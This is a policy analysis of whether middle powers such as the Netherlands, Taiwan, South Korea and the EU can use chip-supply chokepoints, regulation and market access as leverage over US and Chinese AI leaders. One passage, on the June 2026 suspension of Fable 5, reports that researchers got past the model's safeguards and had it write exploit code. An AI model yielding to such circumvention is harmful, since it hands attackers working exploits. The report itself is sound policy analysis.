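# Supply-chain chokepoints, regulation and market access as middle-power leverage over AI leaders

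## Middle powers, AI leaders and the supply chain between them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Other countries buy access to those models, and several also supply the machines, chips and materials needed to train them. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan has TSMC, which fabricates most of the world's AI processors. South Korean firms make most of the memory used with those processors, and Japanese firms supply wafers and chemicals. The European Union has a large market and often regulates it.

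Analysts of AI governance disagree about how much influence middle powers have over the two countries that lead in AI. Some argue that a country without a leading AI developer would do better to use what it already controls than to pay for a rival model. The aim is leverage, the ability to change another party's decision because that party expects a loss if it refuses.

### Who counts as a middle power

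"Middle power" is an old term in international relations and has never had a settled meaning. Scholars have sorted states by material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how their diplomats describe them (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Writers on AI usually use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

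Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer (a company building models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) but has a large enough market, or enough regional influence or regulatory activity, to affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Each such country has to govern models made elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". The definition drops the test of wealth because it would exclude countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample.

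The threshold used to decide which countries host a frontier developer comes from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026, though a single large training run could take either past it. Britain is also hard to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

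The definition leaves out control of an input that AI developers need. With that added, a middle power is a country, or the EU, that hosts no frontier AI developer but is significant because of its economy, its regulation or its control of such an input. An AI leader is either the US or Chinese government, or one of the companies in those countries that build the most capable models. The distinction matters because a government and its companies can want different things, as they did in June 2026.

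Production of frontier models is spread across many developers but concentrated in two states. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of participants' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Counted by developer, production scores about 500, equivalent to about twenty equal firms. Counted by country, it scored about 5,500 in the first seven months of 2026, up from about 3,000 in 2023. The 2026 score is equivalent to fewer than two equal countries.

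Whether the United States or China leads depends on the list. Akimitsu's list for 2025 is broad for a list of frontier models, with 164 entries, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable American models that year, 35 Chinese and eight Korean, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). No third country is close on either list.

### From design software to data centre

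A chip designer, most often Nvidia, uses specialised software to lay out an AI processor's billions of transistors and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC prints it onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, using ASML machines that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Memory makers, mainly in South Korea, stack thin memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor in use. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the resulting modules into servers. Cloud companies install the servers in data centres by the tens of thousands, and AI developers rent them, or buy their own, to train and run models.

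Three market trackers update Akimitsu's map to the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers fabrication, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory, and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* covers the cloud with figures from Synergy Research Group.

| Step | Leading firms and country | Share | Source |
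|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% for the three | Akimitsu |
| AI processor design | Nvidia (US) | 86% | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33% | Counterpoint Research |
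| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Akimitsu |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan) | no comparable figure | |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | 67% for the three | CRN |
| Models | American and Chinese developers | 19% for the largest, by usage on one platform | Akimitsu |

American firms hold the two ends of this chain, and firms in allied or friendly places hold the middle, where single suppliers are hardest to avoid. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, while advanced packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography scores 10,000, the maximum. These last two steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers control them and buyers cannot soon replace those suppliers or work around them.

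TSMC's 72.5% share covers all contract chips, including cheap ones for televisions and power supplies, so it understates the company's share of AI processors. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, but draws on a 2021 study. Models from Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, so this figure does not represent China's share of all AI use.

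The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows why it helps to look at countries as well as firms. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50%, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. This shift lowered the market's concentration score from the 4,174 that Akimitsu reports to roughly 3,900, even as South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%. A buyer could get the two firms to compete on price, but both are subject to the same government.

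Withholding an input is a greater threat than raising its price. Akimitsu points out that when an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If a material makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds a tenth of one per cent, but without the material the chip cannot be made.

China, one of the AI leaders, holds chokepoints of its own further up the supply chain than the chip factories. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. The United States applies its export rules to some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, so the allies in the middle of the table do not have sole say over what they sell. A large market share also does not guarantee leverage, since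 buyers may find substitutes and the other side may retaliate.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the allies experienced the other end of such a dependence through an export control, a legal restriction on who may receive or use a technology. Governments mostly apply these controls to goods that cross a border, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

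Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, released two versions of the same underlying system on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank.

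The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

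The European Commission responded on the Sunday that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. On the Monday its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). National politicians were blunter. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. It also reports that the British MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

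Negotiation between Anthropic and Washington ended the suspension. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes no role for European governments. The company also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, but if its tests were sound, the allies lost access because of a capability that other models on the market already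 had.

The episode is weaker evidence of American coercion than many Europeans implied by calling it a "kill switch". Washington asked the allies for nothing. It was reacting, perhaps clumsily, to a reported security flaw, and Americans lost access to the models along with everyone else. The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

The order still alarmed allied governments, and with reason. It treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence service, and it came without notice or any say for the affected governments or Anthropic. Those governments also had few alternatives. Nolan cites estimates that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its technology, and that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The most capable models that anyone can download and run independently were Chinese, which many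 Western users would also worry about using.

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing regime, with officials apparently improvising the rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone in this way might increase American leverage for now but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. The same would apply to a middle power that cut off supplies of chipmaking machines.

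### Two responses and three aims

Most European politicians responded by calling for Europe to build its own frontier models, and many looked to Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. By comparison, Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter of Oxford doubted that an all-out race was worthwhile if the gap in capability was only a few percentage points, and preferred smaller, more efficient models.

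The other response is to hold something that the leaders need. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the suspension, lists specialising in one part of the supply chain as a strategy, alongside siding with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. In June, though, none of the politicians whom Nolan quotes proposed holding back Dutch machines or Korean memory until the models returned. Brookings argues that they were right not to. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to make the mutual dependence more visible so that all sides have a reason for restraint, and warns that using these inputs to apply pressure would invite a confrontation.

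Whether Brookings is right depends on what the pressure would be for, and people who write about middle powers often run three aims together.

The most modest goal is keeping access to the leaders' models. The company selling a model usually wants this too, so a middle power only has to persuade a government not to interfere. Europeans were asking for this in June.

Shaping how companies build and use their models is harder, because somebody has to accept costs or constraints they would not have chosen. The suspension ended with a change to a model's safeguards that affected users in every country, but the US government had obtained that change. Middle powers have so far attempted little of this kind. Schwab and colleagues find that only 22% of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.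 They also cite Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI policy, who argues that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development is now counterproductive and that these countries should concentrate on how AI is deployed.

Asking a leader to stop or slow its AI development is a far bigger demand than asking it to switch a commercial model back on. A government that thinks its security depends on being ahead in AI would have to give up some of that lead, or let its companies give it up, because a smaller country insisted. A threat strong enough to get the model restored might be far too weak to achieve this.

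A middle power checks an AI leader when it uses its leverage to stop, delay or alter what the leader does. Using that leverage to keep access to the leader's AI is not a check, and can even make checks harder to impose. A health service that relies on the newest American model benefits when the next one arrives on time, and a government that has bargained for guaranteed supply will find it awkward to demand a delay.

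## The case for leverage and the conditions it must meet

The argument for leverage has five premises:

1. An AI leader depends on inputs, regulatory approval or markets that a middle power controls.
2. The leader cannot soon replace them.
3. Losing them would cost the leader more than conceding what the middle power asks for.
4. The middle power could bear the consequences of carrying out its threat.
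5. Acquiring and keeping this control costs less than developing a frontier model.

If the first four conditions hold, the middle power has leverage. If the fifth also holds, leverage is a better use of public money than a national model. Advocates have mostly tried to show that the leaders depend on something, and have written much less about what would happen after a leader refused.

### Who has argued for it

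Anton Leicht made an early version of the case for leverage in a 2025 roadmap for middle powers. Leicht advised them to stay out of the race to build models, buy enough computing power to run crucial systems at home, and concentrate on a bottleneck. A bottleneck here is something other than AI itself that limits what cheap machine intelligence can achieve in the world. Candidates include chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robotics and factories.

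Leicht expects advanced AI to work mainly by making a country's existing factories, laboratories and armed forces more productive, so a superpower in a close contest would gain from allies with plenty of industry. Germany or Japan could offer that industry in exchange for models, computing power and protection. Commercial ties would be enough if AI remained a civilian product, but Leicht thinks governments might come to guard the most capable models even from close allies. The June 2026 order partly confirmed this concern, since the US government stopped Anthropic from making sales it wanted to make.

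Chatham House gives governments more specific steps in a strategy it calls "specialize". They would audit their supply chains for promising niches, invest in one or two, and take powers to block foreign takeovers. They would then negotiate agreements that exchange the speciality for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The advice on takeovers draws on Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss for Britain.

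Weber (2026), in *Europe’s Strategic Indispensability and How to Leverage It*, applies the idea beyond technology, arguing that Europe's export market and the American bases on its soil also make it too important for Washington to abandon. The main evidence is the dispute over Greenland, in which European governments threatened economic retaliation and, in Weber's reading, deterred President Trump.

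The bluntest version comes from Arend Jan Boekestijn, a Dutch historian and former member of parliament. *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe must try to force reciprocity from the US"; Boekestijn, 2026), dated 6 December 2026, argues that the United States should get no more ASML machines unless Europe gets access to advanced American models. Under the proposed deal, Europe would get models and AI chips, the United States would keep its supply of ASML machines, including maintenance and upgrades, and the two would agree on export limits for China. If that failed, he would have Europe talk secretly to Beijing about trading some less sensitive machines for critical minerals.

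Boekestijn starts from the June order but doesn't mention that Washington lifted it eighteen days later, so the grievance is weaker than the essay suggests. Boekestijn also wants Europe to develop its own models and treats leverage as a supplement to them.

The goal in each of these papers is access to AI, a better place in the economy around it, or more diplomatic weight. None proposes using a chokepoint to slow or redirect what the leaders develop.

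### From trading partners to networks

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how trade gives one country leverage over another. Ending a trading relationship hurts both sides, but seldom equally. If a country sells half its exports to a neighbour, and those goods make up two per cent of the neighbour's imports, the exporter will make large concessions to keep the trade going. Barry Eichengreen (2026) explains Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that disruptions harm its partners more than itself.

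In *International Power* (2025), Ernest Liu and David Yang measure the power that trade gives one country over another by comparing how much each relies on imports from the other, with more weight on goods that are hard to replace. They find that China has outsized power over its trading partners and the United States has less than its economic size would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This is mildly encouraging for middle powers because it means leverage depends on what a country sells as well as its size.

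In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own earlier book for neglecting how countries react to being dependent. A dependent country has strong reason to concentrate on escaping, while the dominant one has other concerns. This is a problem for middle powers because the dependent country would be the United States or China, and either could spend far more on escaping than the small trading partners Hirschman had in mind.

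Looking at countries in pairs also misses much of how chip production works. A machine made in the Netherlands determines what a factory in Taiwan can make for a designer in California. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, therefore analyse whole networks. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and because sharing one intermediary saves money. Companies create these hubs for commercial reasons, but a government with authority over one can use it for coercion. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence, and it works in two ways:

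- **The chokepoint effect** is the ability to cut others off from a hub or penalise them for using it.
- **The panopticon effect** is the ability to learn what others are doing from the traffic through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank without it would struggle to move money abroad, and a government that could read its records could track much of the world's finance. An office that licenses exports of chip equipment gets similar information on a smaller scale, because exporters have to tell it who is buying what.

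Farrell and Newman add that a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic institutions capable of using it. The United States could obtain data from internet companies, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut off other countries. States that share authority over a hub have to agree, so the United States needed its allies' cooperation to use SWIFT as a chokepoint. The same problem arises in lithography, because ASML is Dutch but relies on American technology.

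Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and increasingly China were well placed to benefit, although other states might still cause disruption. Advocates of middle-power leverage are therefore stretching a theory about great powers. Drezner warns against stretching it so far that every lopsided trade counts as a weapon (*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, 2020). Networks are distinctive because a country can usually find another trading partner more easily than it can leave a system that everyone else uses.

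### Three conditions and escalation dominance

Controlling a hub does not settle whether a small state can gain anything by threatening to close it. Dylan (2026), in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, investigated this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations over ASML's exports. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that ASML by itself gives the Netherlands little leverage. On this account a middle power has to meet three conditions:

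- It controls a chokepoint that the leading powers cannot easily substitute.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand escalation by the leading power, at least for a relevant period.

A dispute escalates vertically when a state takes stronger measures in the same supply chain, such as withholding parts for the other side's machines. It escalates horizontally when a state moves it to another area, such as banking or military protection. A state has escalation dominance if it can answer each step in a dispute with one that hurts the other side more. A weaker state might win the first exchange and still lose the dispute. If it foresees this, it probably won't start the dispute.

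Dylan says the United States has escalation dominance in chips because American companies lead in design and American technology is used throughout the rest of the supply chain. The United States could use the same companies and technology in a dispute with Japan or South Korea.

These conditions come from one negotiation between allies, so they are better treated as a checklist than a tested theory. The comparison of costs is also incomplete, which is easier to see with numbers.

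### A threat in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. A middle power threatens to withhold an input unless an AI leader makes a concession. Denial would cost the leader 100 in the first year, 60 in the second and 20 in the third, as it gradually finds substitutes, for a total of 180. The concession would cost it 40. If the leader thinks the chance of denial is *p*, refusing costs it 180*p* on average. It therefore does better to yield when

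180*p* > 40, or *p* > 40/180 ≈ 22%.

The leader can think denial unlikely and still give in. But the threshold moves a lot with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss from denial | Cost of conceding | The leader yields if it puts the chance of denial above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| Stocks last through the first year while the leader finds substitutes | 80 | 40 | 50% |
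| The middle power demands more | 180 | 150 | 83% |
| The middle power demands more still | 180 | 200 | No chance is high enough |

A demand to restore access to a commercial model probably belongs near the top of this table. A demand to halt AI development could belong in the last row, where a threat would fail even if the leader fully believed it.

The leader also has to judge whether the middle power would carry out its threat. Suppose that doing so would make the middle power lose 140 (50 in sales and 90 from retaliation) and gain 60. If the leader refuses, the middle power can drop the matter and lose nothing, or carry out the threat and end up 80 worse off. The leader can work this out too, so it puts the chance of denial close to zero, far below 22%, and refuses.

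This threat passes Dylan's comparison of losses, because the leader would lose 180 and the middle power only 140. It still fails, because the middle power would lose more than the 60 it stands to gain. By the same reasoning, a country that cared enough about the outcome could make a believable threat even if it would suffer more than its opponent.

Without retaliation, the middle power would lose 50 to gain 60, and the leader would have to take the threat seriously. So the threat's credibility depends largely on whether the leader would retaliate, and the leader's own threat is credible only if carrying it out would gain the leader more than it lost. Boekestijn points out that if Washington disrupted ASML, it would indirectly harm the production of Nvidia's and Intel's chips at TSMC. That makes American retaliation against ASML less certain, though Washington could choose a different target.

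A government can try to make a self-damaging threat more believable by carrying it out in stages. If losses shrink in proportion, the leader would lose 18 and the middle power 14 from a step one-tenth the size. The leader would rather lose 18 than concede 40, so the small step works only if the leader expects more to follow. A reputation for following through would help create that expectation, but a country that has never used its chokepoint does not have one.

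Real governments do not know these numbers, and each side may misjudge the other's. This can favour the side making the threat, since an AI leader that cannot rule out losing access may prefer to make a small concession. It can also lead both sides into a dispute that neither wanted.

### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

In 2025 China used a chokepoint against the United States and gained from it. The chokepoint was rare earths, a group of 17 elements. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences to export magnets and seven rare earths.

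The dispute widened in the autumn. On 29 September, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025), the US Affiliates Rule took effect, extending export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and equipment, and some battery materials. For the first time it also claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States already claimed similar authority over some foreign-made chips and chip equipment under its foreign direct product rule.

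Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, according to EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025), and dropped a planned 100% tariff. China suspended its October controls for a year. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and several other materials to American users and their suppliers, Fortune (2025) reported.

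The White House said those licences effectively ended the April controls. Global Rift, a small newsletter, reports that exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the original seven elements in December 2026. If so, China kept a working system for restricting supply after the truce.

Beijing has also kept the truce short. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that Beijing similarly extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, to 27 January.

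The evidence that China's rare-earth controls won US concessions is strongest for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the suspension as given "in return for" China's delay of the October controls. The tariff cut is harder to attribute to the rare-earth controls, because China also promised to buy American soybeans and suspend some farm tariffs.

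The concessions were real but fairly minor. The Affiliates Rule was six weeks old, and the 100% tariff had never taken effect. China checked Washington to a degree by getting it to reverse recent escalation, but the American restrictions that mattered most for AI, the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that began in October 2022, stayed in place.

The effect may last longer than the deal. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo (2026), a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the licensing system to constrain American action against China for at least a decade. The forecast supports his criticism of the chip controls, but he gives concrete reasons for it. American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and he thinks replacing even part of the Chinese supply chain will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

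China met all three of Dylan's conditions reasonably well. The United States had no quick substitute. Akimitsu scores rare-earth processing at 8,100 on the concentration index, the same as advanced chip packaging, but finds that reserves are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could build refineries, given time. Denial also probably cost China little revenue, because materials that form a tiny part of a product's cost bring in little compared with the value of the production they can stop. By contrast, each of ASML's most advanced machines sells for at least $220 million.

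China could also withstand retaliation better than most countries. It has a huge home market and other minerals to withhold, and it doesn't rely on American troops for its defence. Its commerce ministry had been working on a comprehensive licensing system since 2022, so China had the institutions that Farrell and Newman consider necessary. A middle power might supply something as hard to replace as China's exports but fall short of China in every other respect. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, for example, all rely on the United States for their defence.

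A chokepoint can evidently still provide leverage after at least one use. China had already used this one in 2010, when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute. Drezner judged ten years later that this had weakened China's coercive power in the long term. But despite fifteen years' warning, other countries did not build enough capacity. China still refined nearly all the world's supply in 2025, and Washington still gave way. American efforts to replace the supply are larger this time, however.

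### Objections and replies

Two recent lists of objections to middle-power leverage come from people sympathetic to it. Ward-Jackson's *The Limits of Leverage* gives five, and *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, gives a very similar set. Both rely mainly on the example of ASML, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Ward-Jackson thinks all five problems can be overcome.

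#### Does the government control the company?

The claim that a middle power controls an input often conflates its government with a private company. Ward-Jackson sees no established way for Western governments to enlist their leading firms in economic disputes, whereas China and even the United States have more experience of doing so. Such a company also has its own customers and shareholders, and may lobby against its government.

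Advocates can reply that governments already decide who may receive sensitive exports, and are gaining stronger powers over foreign investment. But a government that may refuse a licence for security reasons may not be allowed to refuse one as a bargaining tool. Boekestijn concedes that current Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows trade countermeasures against a country that puts economic pressure on the EU, but in Boekestijn's view, an American refusal to supply certain models does not by itself meet the instrument's definition of coercion.

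Dutch law does not currently let the government make full use of the country's position in the supply chain. Parliament could change the law, and doing so in advance might even make the threat more credible, because it would show that the government had thought about using it.

#### Will the leader find a substitute?

Using a chokepoint encourages the other side to replace it. Ward-Jackson compares a chokepoint to a bee sting: "you can use it, but then you lose it". American chip controls led China to invest heavily in its own industry, and Triolo adds that Chinese toolmakers have become more competitive abroad as a result. If a government knows that carrying out a threat would ruin its best industry, it will hesitate, and the other side will expect it to.

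There are two good replies. First, some substitutes take a very long time to develop, and Drezner notes that technologies requiring enormous fixed investment are less vulnerable to disruption. Second, leaders may look for substitutes whatever the middle power does. China is already investing in its own EUV machines, so never provoking Beijing would not preserve the monopoly indefinitely. If leverage will decline anyway, there is a case for bargaining with it early, as Leicht recommends.

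The replies work less well against the United States. It has shown less urgency about replacing ASML because it has had little reason to fear losing access. A Dutch threat would give it that reason, and American engineers would not start from nothing, since ASML's subsidiary Cymer already develops the light source in San Diego. The threat's value to a middle power depends on whether a substitute would arrive before the dispute ended. A few years of leverage might be enough to settle a disagreement about model access but not to maintain a lasting limit on AI development.

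#### Is the concession worth less than the loss?

An AI leader that regards the technology as central to its security may accept heavy losses before it concedes. It may also resent yielding in public, which makes any concession harder. Much of the damage from withholding supplies could fall on other countries. Boekestijn acknowledges that withholding ASML machines from the American supply chain could harm Asian allies, including Taiwan.

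A middle power can respond by asking for less, or by asking for something that people inside the leading country already want. AI companies, for example, want foreign customers, but they would be less helpful in a dispute about slowing their own research. The premise is therefore plausible for modest demands, but no one has shown that it holds for the largest ones.

#### Can the middle power bear the consequences?

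The two lists are most persuasive on this premise. Sim and colleagues note that ASML sells its most advanced machines to very few customers and stays ahead partly by working closely with them and learning from their data. In an extreme case, cutting off a key market could destroy the company.

The middle power's dependence in other fields makes this worse. The Netherlands may have the stronger position in lithography, but it relies on American cloud services, military protection and a financial system that Washington largely controls. Ward-Jackson suggests that owning ASML has led other countries to push the Dutch around more, and cites Nexperia, a Netherlands-based chipmaker, as another example. During a dispute over Nexperia between Europe, China and the United States in late 2025, China halted chip exports to Europe, which disrupted car production.

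Retaliation hurts the leader too, and a wide transatlantic dispute would endanger American bases and exports as well as European firms. Weber's account of Greenland suggests that Washington takes such risks seriously. It is limited evidence, however, because the threats of economic retaliation accompanied a quarrel about an ally's territory, where Europeans had far more at stake than access to a software product. A government can also limit the damage from retaliation by starting with small, reversible steps, or spread it by acting jointly with other suppliers.

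None of these responses gives a single middle power escalation dominance over the United States. At best they make a dispute damaging enough that Washington would rather avoid it, which could suffice when the demand is small. This premise is the weakest of the five for countries that depend on American protection.

#### Is leverage cheaper than a model?

A country that threatens to use its companies as diplomatic leverage could become a worse place to build a company. Founders may set up elsewhere if they expect the government to block their sales during a dispute, and customers may prefer a supplier in a country less likely to do so. Over time, that would erode the industries that gave the country its leverage.

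Most of this cost comes from using the leverage, or appearing likely to. A country that merely owns a chokepoint earns money from it, and Leicht notes that stronger industry would still be worth having if AI proved disappointing. The economics are much less favourable if a country must first create the chokepoint. Chatham House warns that this takes large investments and good predictions about where AI is heading, and that nobody knows which companies will become the ASMLs and TSMCs of the 2030s. A government might spend heavily on a niche that never becomes indispensable.

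The premise is easiest to accept for the few places that already control an important step in the supply chain. Most other countries have a choice between two uncertain investments.

### Holding leverage as a deterrent

Sim and colleagues recommend that a government with a chokepoint keep it as a deterrent and avoid using it routinely, work within a coalition of allies, and protect the industry so that the chokepoint lasts. This policy is more cautious than Boekestijn's because it reserves the threat for when another country acts first.

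The invented numbers also show why deterrence is easier than extracting a concession. Suppose the leader would gain 10 by cutting the middle power off from its models, and the middle power would lose 150. If withholding the input would restore access, the middle power would now lose 140 to recover 150, so its threat becomes believable. The leader gives up only 10 by keeping access open, so it should do so if it sees more than about a 6% chance of losing the input, compared with 22% in the original example.

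Ward-Jackson's bee-sting objection still applies, because a country that would ruin its own industry by retaliating may not deter anyone. Deterrence also mainly protects existing arrangements. It could help a middle power keep access to models, or discourage a leader from punishing it for regulating them. If the middle power wants the leader to accept a new safety requirement or slow down, it is asking for a change, so the higher thresholds apply again.

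A deterrent works only if officials have it in mind when they make a decision. For example, a European threat to withhold machines might have had no effect on the June 2026 order if nobody drafting the order was thinking about Europe. To deter such decisions, governments would have to make their likely response known beforehand, including to the officials who handle AI security and have little to do with trade.

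## What withholding ASML's machines would do to AI production

A Dutch embargo on ASML's machines would take time to work. Chipmakers would keep running the machines they already own, so AI companies would not lose any chips until the time when the undelivered machines would have started making them.

### How a lithography machine prints a chip

Chipmakers build chips in many patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make one layer, a chipmaker deposits a thin film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto the photoresist. The chipmaker then develops the pattern, etches away the uncovered material, cleans off the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report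 for 2025.

The fineness of the pattern depends mainly on the light and the optics. Engineers describe the relationship with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm). They are called immersion machines because they have a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer, which increases the numerical aperture. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, a wavelength about fourteen times shorter, although the water in DUV machines makes up part of the difference.

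EUV light is difficult to produce. The machine releases 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and a laser hits each droplet twice, heating it to about 220,000°C so that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. The mirrors send the light to a mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and then shrink the reflected image onto the wafer. The machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again until it has covered the surface. ASML's current standard model can print 220 wafers an hour.

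A newer type, High-NA EUV, increases the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With the same k₁, the smallest features it can print are 40% smaller. ASML expects chipmakers to begin using these machines for mass production in 2027.

Advanced chips need EUV only for their finest layers. DUV machines print most of the others, so a factory needs both.

### Why no rival sells an EUV machine

ASML's monopoly is due in large part to American policy. Dylan traces it to 1996, when Congress cut funding for EUV research and Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss formed another consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors. ASML obtained a licence to make EUV machines, then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence.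 That left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

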